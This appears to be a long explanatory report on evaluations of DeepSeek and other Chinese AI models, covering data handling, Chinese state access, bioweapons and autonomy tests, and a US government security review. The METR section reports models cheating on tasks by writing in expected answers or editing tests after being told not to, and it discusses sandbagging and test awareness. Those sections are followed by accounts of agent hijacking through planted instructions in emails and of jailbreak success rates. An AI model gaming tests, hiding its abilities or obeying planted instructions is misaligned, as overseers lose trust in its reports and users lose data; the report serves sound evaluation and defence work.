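No published test seems to have found spyware or hidden data transmission in DeepSeek's weights. Weights are only numbers and can't open an internet connection. Separate software does the calculations, and users can choose software that DeepSeek didn't write. NowSecure urged companies to ban the app but suggested that they run the model themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft. CAISI's tests on its own servers sent nothing to DeepSeek.

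Downloaded models still need some care, because they can come with helper code and some older file formats can run hidden commands when opened. A cautious organisation inspects both. Unwanted behaviour learned in training is harder to rule out, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Researchers have reported one suspicious pattern, in which prompts with politically sensitive terms led to less secure code, but that is a different problem from data leaving the machine. A model with no tools and no internet connection can't send data anywhere. An agent with access to email could, which is a reason to restrict and monitor any agent, whoever made the model.

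The table shows whom each finding from early 2025 could have affected.

| Finding | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's website | DeepSeek's API | Host outside China, or own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and keys in an open database | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Device data sent unencrypted | Yes, on iPhones | Not tested | No | No |
| Login code linked to China Mobile | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | No |
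| Prompts passed to Volcano Engine | Yes | Probably | Not known | No |
| Data held in China, within the state's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

NowSecure had not examined the Android app. The last column means only that the data's safety depends on someone other than DeepSeek. An American host, or a company running the model for its own staff, could also leave a database open, as DeepSeek did.

### Access by the Chinese state

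DeepSeek's open database, the key left inside its app and the missing sections of its privacy policy are failures that could have happened at any young company that suddenly had millions of users. DeepSeek fixed several of them within weeks of hearing about them.

DeepSeek can't fix the risk created by Chinese law the way it could fix a flaw in its app. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. DHS says Chinese law also gives the government's cyber and intelligence agencies extensive authority to get into private companies' systems. Since DeepSeek keeps its users' chats on servers in China, officials could obtain them without hacking anything, and better encryption in the app wouldn't prevent this.

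Outside testers can't measure the risk that DeepSeek will hand user data to Chinese intelligence, because any handover would happen inside the company and wouldn't show up in a phone's traffic. Neither NowSecure nor Feroot claimed to have seen one, and DHS also describes only what could happen. The case therefore rests on the law and on whether Chinese intelligence would want the data, which it very plausibly would. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at DHS and the National Security Agency, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek raised all the concerns that TikTok did, but with far more revealing information.

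Ordinary security failures can also help a foreign state. NowSecure points out that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American internet providers in late 2024, could have intercepted or altered the app's unencrypted traffic.

American agencies, too, can compel American companies to hand over foreigners' data. Largely for that reason, the EU's highest court struck down two successive agreements on sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. The EU approved a replacement in 2023. Berlin objects that users lack enforceable rights and effective legal remedies in China. For a German user, then, DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ mainly in how much legal protection comes with the transfer, while for an American official the difference is whether a rival government can read the chats. This helps explain why Washington treats the matter as national security and Berlin treats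 it as data protection.

### Whether Western services faced the same tests

Privacy regulators also examined Western AI companies in much the same way. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that South Korea's commission had inspected six major AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The commission noted that ChatGPT also sends Korean users' data abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without telling or asking its users. Training on users' conversations was also common among AI companies, but DeepSeek offered no way to opt out until March 17, 2025. Forrester's *Oops! It Did It Again* reports that Italy's Garante sent DeepSeek the same questions it had earlier sent OpenAI.

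The security companies Wiz, NowSecure and Feroot each reported on DeepSeek alone, when any finding about it would make headlines. NowSecure acknowledged that many apps collect data in the same way, and called DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique". Without the same measurements for the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, we can't tell whether DeepSeek's app was unusually bad, though the open database was a serious failure by any standard.

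Western services have leaked conversations as well. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT later that month, citing the leak among its reasons. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI negotiated and made changes.

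## Anthropic's bioweapons test and METR's autonomy tests of DeepSeek

In early 2025, two organisations tested DeepSeek's models for dangers that they also look for in American models. Anthropic checked whether DeepSeek's model would help with biological weapons. METR, an American nonprofit, measured how much technical work DeepSeek's models could do without human help. METR published its methods and scores, but the only public account of Anthropic's test seems to be a few sentences its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview.

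### Amodei's statement

In February 2025, Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He didn't think the models of the day were "literally dangerous" in this way, but said they might be later that year or the next.

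Anthropic set out to test capability, but Amodei mostly discussed refusals when he described the results. He implied that DeepSeek's model had produced some hard-to-find information, though his caveat implies that it wasn't enough to make an attack much easier. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, understood him the same way. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), he describes the model as having few if any guardrails but not yet being highly capable in biology.

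Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, what it had asked, how the model had scored or which other models had done better. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test without these details, and some could change what the result means. If Anthropic ran the downloaded weights, it tested a model without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. If the other models were mostly Claude and its closed rivals, it is hardly surprising that an open-weight model came last. The result would be more damning if Llama and other open-weight models had refused and DeepSeek's hadn't.

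"No blocks whatsoever" is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own tests, in which R1 gave safe answers to about three quarters of plainly worded harmful questions. The subject matter most likely explains the difference. DeepSeek's description of its safety categories doesn't mention biological weapons, and many questions in biology tests look like ordinary laboratory science. Likewise, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests refused a substantial share of questions in only one of the company's four biology tests.

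Amodei also had reasons to stress DeepSeek's failings. He runs a competitor, and he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter American limits on chip sales to China, including an end to sales of Nvidia's H20. He wanted the United States to aim for a two-year lead, part of which American companies could use to make their models safe. Evidence that a Chinese developer was careless would support that case. But his caveat made DeepSeek look less alarming, and he said he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods. His claim about DeepSeek's failings is probably true, though limited.

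Cisco had published its 100% attack success rate shortly before, and news reports that set the two findings side by side can mislead readers. Neither finding shows that R1 gives bioweapon instructions every time someone asks. Cisco used jailbreaks, took most of its requests from other subjects and didn't check whether the answers would work. Amodei gave no percentage and didn't say that Anthropic had used jailbreaks. Both findings indicate that it was easy to get answers from DeepSeek's model, which is a matter of safeguards. CAISI later measured safeguards on biology questions in newer Chinese models.

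Anthropic has since published figures on hacking for at least one Chinese model. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's researchers describe giving several models 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal test of breaking into programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of its attempts and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Readers can use these details to judge how close GLM-5.3 came, but they can't make a similar judgement about bioweapons from Amodei's remark.

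### How much biology the models knew

The best-known measure of dangerous biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, especially working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The questions, some of which include images, are hard to answer by searching the web, and a model must pick out every correct statement in a list. Virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

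SecureBio reports refusals separately from knowledge. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the viruses that experts consider most open to misuse. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions, but it outperformed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on those it did answer. If SecureBio had marked refusals as wrong answers, Claude Opus 4 would have had one of the lowest scores despite being one of the most knowledgeable models.

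OpenAI had SecureBio run the VCT and three related tests on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. So Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology and web browsing. On SecureBio's tests, this version scored about as well on average as o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, and about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser.

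R1-0528 was therefore only slightly behind o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level for biology, which a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This supports what Amodei said about the models of early 2025, but the margin was small. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High level.

OpenAI also ran its own biology tests on R1-0528 and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of these tests, the Chinese models came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. They did significantly worse on TroubleshootingBench, a new test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where even the ordinary gpt-oss beat them. OpenAI wrote that test, which may have given its model some advantage, though the questions were new to all the models.

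These scores probably understate what an attacker could get from the Chinese models, because OpenAI gave none of them the extra training that it gave gpt-oss. OpenAI had a reason to want them to score high, because releasing another open-weight model would add little risk if strong ones were already available. In the test where gpt-oss had refused most questions, some of the comparison models also refused questions, and OpenAI used jailbreaks to get answers. If R1-0528 was one of the models that refused, "no blocks whatsoever" was no longer true of DeepSeek's models by the summer.

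### Adler's "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

Adler was less worried about R1 than about a later model. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek roughly matched it four months later. In May 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Adler argued that other developers would soon match that ability too, and asked what would happen if one of them was DeepSeek.

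Anthropic had put extra protections around Claude Opus 4, both to block bioweapons questions and to make the weights harder to steal. Neither protection works once a developer releases the weights publicly, and American law couldn't require DeepSeek to withhold its weights. Adler concedes that Anthropic had some incentive to call DeepSeek's model the most worrying it had tested. He also acknowledges that Anthropic may have overestimated the danger, since few people want to carry out a bioweapons attack and the materials may be harder to get than the knowledge. He still considers it reckless to rely on those obstacles, and proposes mandatory testing in the United States and agreements with China.

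On written tests, much of what Adler predicted has happened. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released an open-weight model called Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 60.7% for GLM-5.2 and about 60% each for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. These scores are apparently from SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on that test in April 2026, so the Chinese models would be less than five points behind it. Since several Chinese companies have reached the same level, DeepSeek's model is no longer the obvious one to worry about.

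### Whether high scores mean real danger

Ho and Berg doubt that such scores show how dangerous a model is. A model that scores badly probably adds little risk, but one that scores well may or may not be useful to an attacker. The tests leave out much of what makes a bioweapon hard to build, including access to a well-equipped laboratory and the manual skill that comes only with practice. Ho and Berg rate the VCT above the other common tests because it covers practical problems that textbooks don't. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4 because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger.

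They looked at what eight AI developers had published about biological risk. Four large American developers had published something, and Anthropic had reported ten different tests for Claude Opus 4 alone. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral had published nothing, so the divide in mid-2025 was not simply between America and China.

A laboratory trial tested more directly whether AI models help novices with the lab work involved in making a virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told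 them which materials to pick. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

Few people completed the three core tasks, with four of the 77 who had AI succeeding (5.2%) and five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

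The trial included no Chinese models, but it is relevant to Amodei's remark. Its models were newer than the one Anthropic had tested, and probably better at biology. If they made so little difference to novices over eight weeks, DeepSeek's model of February 2025 is very unlikely to have made more. The model's missing safeguards posed little danger in themselves, though they were a bad sign about DeepSeek's priorities.

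The same reasoning doesn't apply to the Chinese models of late 2026. GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out months after the trial ended. So few participants finished the trial that it could have missed a real effect, and it tested only beginners. A trained biologist might use a model quite differently, and could recognise a wrong DNA sequence. Current evidence indicates that these models have extensive knowledge of relevant biology and that their refusals are easy to remove. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with any of them.

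### METR's tests and the 50% time horizon

METR tests whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own, and usually works with the companies that make them. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 reports from March 2023 to November 2025. The only three that METR marks as having had no company involvement are the three on Chinese models, which cover DeepSeek-V3 (February 12, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 (March 5) and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models (June 27). METR tested copies hosted by other companies.

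METR tested V3 on 83 tasks and R1 on 76. Many of the tasks involve hacking, AI research or the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive on other computers, while others are ordinary software engineering. The model works at a command line, where it can run programs, see the results and try again. METR deliberately made the tasks easier than real cybercrime or AI research, so failure is fairly reassuring, but success wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous.

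METR reduces each model's results to one number, the 50% time horizon. It first times human experts on the tasks, which take them between five minutes and eight hours. It then runs the model on each task, usually at least five times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *P*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

The fit finds the values of *a* and *b* that best match the model's successes and failures. When *P* is 50%, the left side is zero, so ln *t* = *a*/*b*. That value of *t* is the time horizon. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a model can't get a long horizon from one narrow skill.

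A 30-minute horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. METR later estimated R1's 50% horizon at 27 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 4 minutes. The curve through those two points implies that R1 would complete about a quarter of tasks that take an expert two hours.

### What METR found in V3 and R1

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* gives V3 a time horizon of about 30 minutes, level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR concluded that the best open-weight models were about six months behind the best models of any kind, a much smaller gap than before.

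METR also checked whether V3's published benchmark results were inflated by test questions in its training data. It gave V3 reworded questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, along with 18 unreleased GPQA questions. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and slightly better on the unreleased ones, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

R1 did hardly any better than V3 in METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, with a horizon of about 35 minutes to V3's 33 on the same tasks. This surprised METR because R1 had beaten V3 by at least 30 percentage points on two competitive programming tests. Unlike contest problems, which need one good answer, METR's tasks take many steps and require a model to recover from mistakes. R1 sometimes invented the output of commands it had never run, and it was bad at fixing its own errors.

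METR tested AI research separately, with six open-ended problems in improving machine-learning systems. Given eight hours on each problem, V3 performed at about the 24th percentile of human experts. R1 reached the 28th percentile with 16 hours. Each model needed 16 hours to do what o1 did in one hour. METR concluded that neither was likely to speed up AI research significantly. It also found no strong evidence that either model could carry out cyberattacks, or copy itself and survive, better than an expert working for half an hour.

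### The June 2025 comparison

For its third report, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models on a larger set of tasks. This table shows some of the results, in minutes, with American models for comparison. The third column is METR's confidence range for the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5 | 2–11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 18 | 9–35 | 4 |
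| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 27 | 14–51 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025) | 23 | 11–42 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 | 13–64 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 | 13–58 | 5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 | 18–82 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 54 | 28–89 | 15 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 | 46–169 | 20 |

METR's main finding was that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working alone as the best models of late 2024. R1-0528, released in May 2025, scored between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were five to seven months older. Its 50% horizon was a third of o3's. R1's figure fell from 35 minutes in March to 27 in June because METR had changed the tasks, so horizons are best compared within the same report.

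DeepSeek looks further behind on reliability. R1-0528 had a slightly longer 50% horizon than the original R1, but its 80% horizon was not any longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about four times as long. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but an attacker who needs every step of a long operation to work would care more about the 80% figure than the 50% one.

METR may have underestimated the DeepSeek models. It spent about one working day trying to get the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. V3 had improved significantly when METR changed the software that turns it into an agent, and METR thought some training in agent work could considerably improve both V3 and R1. Because METR worked without DeepSeek, it also didn't know how DeepSeek's own version of V3 called outside tools, so it had the model write its commands as marked blocks of text.

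An attacker can also retry a failed task. louismegatron, a forum user who reanalysed METR's data, argues that a Chinese model run twice can match the best American model of the same period and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. METR's figures imply that R1-0528 would succeed about 33% of the time on 92-minute tasks, which o3 completes half the time. Two attempts would raise that to 55%.

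The true gain would be smaller, because some tasks of that length are easy for R1-0528 and others are nearly impossible, and a second attempt helps little with either. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked. That is often easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and much harder in research. But failed hacking attempts can alert the victim.

The same forum user found no Chinese models in the data for METR's revised 2026 version of the test, although the earlier data included Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR skips some releases because its capacity is limited. METR's comparison is therefore much better evidence about DeepSeek's 2025 models than about the Chinese models people use now.

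### Cheating and awareness of tests

METR's June report also counted how often the models tried to cheat, a measure of propensity. Each model made 1,048 attempts at METR's tasks. Another AI model flagged suspicious attempts, and METR's staff checked the ones it rated most suspicious. R1-0528 tried to cheat 15 times, V3 10 times and the original R1 twice. Most often, a model wrote in the answers a test expected, or changed the test itself after METR had told it not to. None of the cheating attempts earned a full score. The counts are low, but they include only attempts that the other model flagged.

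METR also warned that its tests wouldn't reliably catch sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, notes that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic had already shown that leading models can often tell tests from real use. Singapore-based Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test for its June 2026 report on Chinese models. The test puts a model in an invented situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Constantin reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for awareness of being tested, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, against nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. Constantin writes that the models also adjusted their answers, but Chow describes them only as recognising tests and says they could go on to game them. A model can write that a situation looks invented without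 changing how it acts.

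## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which the White House had ordered two months earlier. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models by a government agency.

### What the White House asked for

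The orders are in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House list of policies that opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points, according to *Total Policy Actions*, an index of the plan's instructions. (Frontier models are the most capable of their time.) It also told CAISI to look for "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

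The White House separately instructed CAISI to work with the developers of frontier models to test for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. American developers could agree to such a partnership, but DeepSeek was never likely to. The plan therefore tied weapons tests to cooperative developers, and tests for vulnerabilities and propaganda to adversaries.

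The White House's reason for studying American models first was that America leads in AI, so the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, according to the passage quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. This makes sense for capabilities. If GPT-5 can help with a dangerous experiment, a Chinese model will probably be able to do the same some months later. But tests of GPT-5 can't show whether the Chinese model will refuse to help.

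The table matches the White House's instructions with what CAISI reported in its public release.

| What CAISI was to assess | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Agreement with Communist Party talking points | How often models repeated state narratives |
| Malign foreign influence | The same state-narrative test |
| Security vulnerabilities | Agent hijacking and jailbreaks |
| Backdoors and other malicious behaviour | No test named |
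| Capabilities of US and adversary systems | Performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Adoption of foreign systems | Growth in downloads |
| State of international competition | Performance, cost and adoption compared |
| Weapons and cyber risks of frontier models | Hacking benchmarks, but no weapons test named |

### The models and how CAISI ran them

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek had released that August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All the American models therefore came from two companies that put a lot of work into getting their models to refuse harmful requests. MeriTalk points out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which had a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. CAISI also didn't test Meta's Llama.

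CAISI tested the models on a total of 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered security and censorship.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models from their weights on local machines, not through their makers' APIs. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never published the weights of the other three. CAISI must have reached those three through a hosted service, so only these American models could have had a provider's filters around them. CAISI's later comparisons have the same mismatch. The security results therefore don't show how DeepSeek's own filtered app would have performed.

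It's less clear which American models CAISI used for comparison in each security test. Its release compares DeepSeek with "evaluated U.S. frontier models" on hijacking and with "U.S. reference models" on jailbreaks, without naming either group. The different wording may mean that gpt-oss, which was not a frontier model, counted only in the jailbreak comparison. Whether that guess is right matters for one of the main criticisms of the evaluation.

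CAISI called its results preliminary and said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", MeriTalk reports. It also said that including a model was not a claim of its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that CAISI's researchers limited their findings to the particular set-ups they used, and wanted later work to cover more domains and ways of deploying the models.

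### Agent hijacking

CAISI had been working on hijacking tests since at least January 2025, when NIST described one built on AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which people might use an agent: an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank.

In a test of this kind, the evaluator typically gives the agent simulated tools, such as a mailbox it can read and send from, and an ordinary job, such as summarising the day's messages. One message the agent has to read for the job contains text from the attacker, perhaps telling it to send the user's login code to an outside address. The evaluator then checks what the agent did with its tools. If it sent the code, the attack worked, even if the agent also wrote a good summary. The evaluator repeats the test with other jobs and other malicious instructions.

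In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow the malicious instructions. CAISI chose R1-0528 because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1 was newer and more capable but less secure, so upgrading to it for better performance also made an agent easier to hijack.

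"Twelve times" could describe 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%, which a business would treat very differently. For individual tasks, Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and the leading American model in none.

Neither of those figures is for R1-0528, but they give an idea of the scale. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a twelvefold gap means the American average was at most about 8%. If R1-0528 did somewhat better than the other DeepSeek models, the American average was probably around 3%, and about a third of the attacks on R1-0528 succeeded. At that rate, it would be unsafe to let such an agent read strangers' emails while it has access to passwords.

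A 4% rate isn't safe either, because attackers can send more than one email. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, 17 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

At 37%, two attempts are enough to pass that mark. Real attempts aren't fully independent, as was also true of retries on METR's tasks. But attackers can also vary the message between attempts.

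*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's CAISI, describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Participants found at least one attack that worked on every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

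Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Someone who finds a way to hijack Claude may therefore be able to use the same attack to hijack DeepSeek's models.

The contest is also a reason not to treat the ratio of 12 as a fixed property of the models. Known attacks tend to make the strongest models look safer than they are, because their developers have had time to train against them. A better attack could raise a 4% rate many times over, but it can't triple a 37% rate, since that would exceed 100%. As attacks improve, the ratio will probably shrink while both groups of users become less safe.

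### Jailbreaks

In its other security test, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests and applied a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Ticong gives slightly different ranges, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, and says CAISI used publicly available jailbreak prompts. The 8% fits inside the American range, but R1-0528's 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range, so the two sources may cover different models or different sets of requests. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap of more than 80 points between DeepSeek and the American models. Even if CAISI had used only 50 requests, as Cisco did, results of 47 and 4 out of 50 would give 95% intervals of about 83% to 99% and 2% to 19%, which are far apart.

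What the requests asked for is less clear. Ticong names phishing and malware, and groups the rest as "other restricted uses". CAISI's release doesn't list categories, so some requests may have concerned weapons. The release reports the response rate but not whether the answers were correct, so this was purely a safeguard test, like Cisco's.

DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests support CAISI's finding, since they had shown a similar gap between the original R1 and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's tests also showed that DeepSeek's May update hadn't fixed the problem.

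CAISI's gap is much larger than the one Cisco found between R1 and GPT-4o, probably for two reasons. Cisco's program kept adapting its attacks, while CAISI's figure comes from one common technique, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released better-defended models since January. Meanwhile, Huawei had worked with Zhejiang University to produce a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If so, this is further evidence that DeepSeek could have added refusals itself.

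### Performance, cost and adoption

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. It also found that GPT-5-mini, a smaller model with about the same ability as V3.1, cost 35% less on average for similar results across the 13 performance benchmarks. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though from a low starting point, because few people had heard of the company before R1.

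The cost finding surprised many people because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, and a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs more words or more attempts. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek costs 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents for a task that costs a dollar with V3.1, V3.1 is about 54% more expensive.

The finding was also going out of date as CAISI published it. MEXC's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* reports that DeepSeek had released newer models in the preceding weeks and cut its API prices by more than half, with no loss of performance according to Artificial Analysis. If the cost of a task fell in proportion, a task that had cost $1 with V3.1 would cost less than 50 cents, which is cheaper than with GPT-5-mini. In 2026, NIST found DeepSeek's next main model, V4, cheaper than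 its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI based its cost comparison on API prices. Those prices don't apply to users who run V3.1 on their own machines, which they can't do with GPT-5-mini. These users pay for hardware and electricity instead, and may spend less or more than they would through the API, depending on how heavily they use the machines.

In its release, CAISI says that DeepSeek lags in adoption but has driven a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models, and adoption figures support both claims. MEXC reports that American companies still had the most downloads overall on Hugging Face, but that users there had shared more modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's models combined. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that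 CAISI used for comparison received in its first month.

### What CAISI didn't report

CAISI's release doesn't mention any tests of whether DeepSeek's models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or any tests of automated AI research, deception or other unprompted misbehaviour. The full report is 69 pages long, according to *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025), but accounts of it by Axios, Ticong, MeriTalk and Daily Security Review don't mention any such tests either. The benchmarks whose scores CAISI later reprinted cover hacking, software engineering, science, general knowledge and mathematics.

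CAISI could have tested DeepSeek for weapons risks. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick reorganised it in June 2025, he gave it the job of evaluating risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", in the words of a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). He also told it to lead evaluations of adversaries' AI. Testing DeepSeek on biology would have satisfied both instructions. CAISI may have done so and kept the results private, since a government has good reason not to publicise what information about pathogens people could get from a freely downloadable model. Its later reports on Chinese models include biology questions.

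Hacking is the exception, because CAISI measured it as a capability. However, it presented DeepSeek's low scores as evidence that American models were better. An evaluator worried about misuse would instead see GPT-5 as the most dangerous model in the same table, and V3.1 as a weaker one that anyone could download and use without supervision. V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. CAISI doesn't discuss in its release whether that is enough to help a criminal.

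Backdoors are the most surprising omission, since the White House had explicitly asked about them. They are very hard to test for, because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can run a model thousands of times without activating the backdoor. Some tests would still have been possible, such as checking whether V3.1 wrote less secure code for users who mentioned Taiwan or the US Navy.

CAISI also didn't examine DeepSeek's app or its handling of user data, which had worried regulators most that spring. Politicians still applied CAISI's findings to the app. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The best arguments for such a ban are about data sent to China, which CAISI didn't measure. Its hijacking results concern agents with access to tools, but most people with DeepSeek on their phones used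 it as a chatbot.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Lutnick introduced the results as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had said it wasn't asserting any model's superiority, even on a specific task.

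The scores support Lutnick's claims in some subjects but not in others. They are percentages of tasks solved, from a table that NIST reprinted when it evaluated a later Chinese model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
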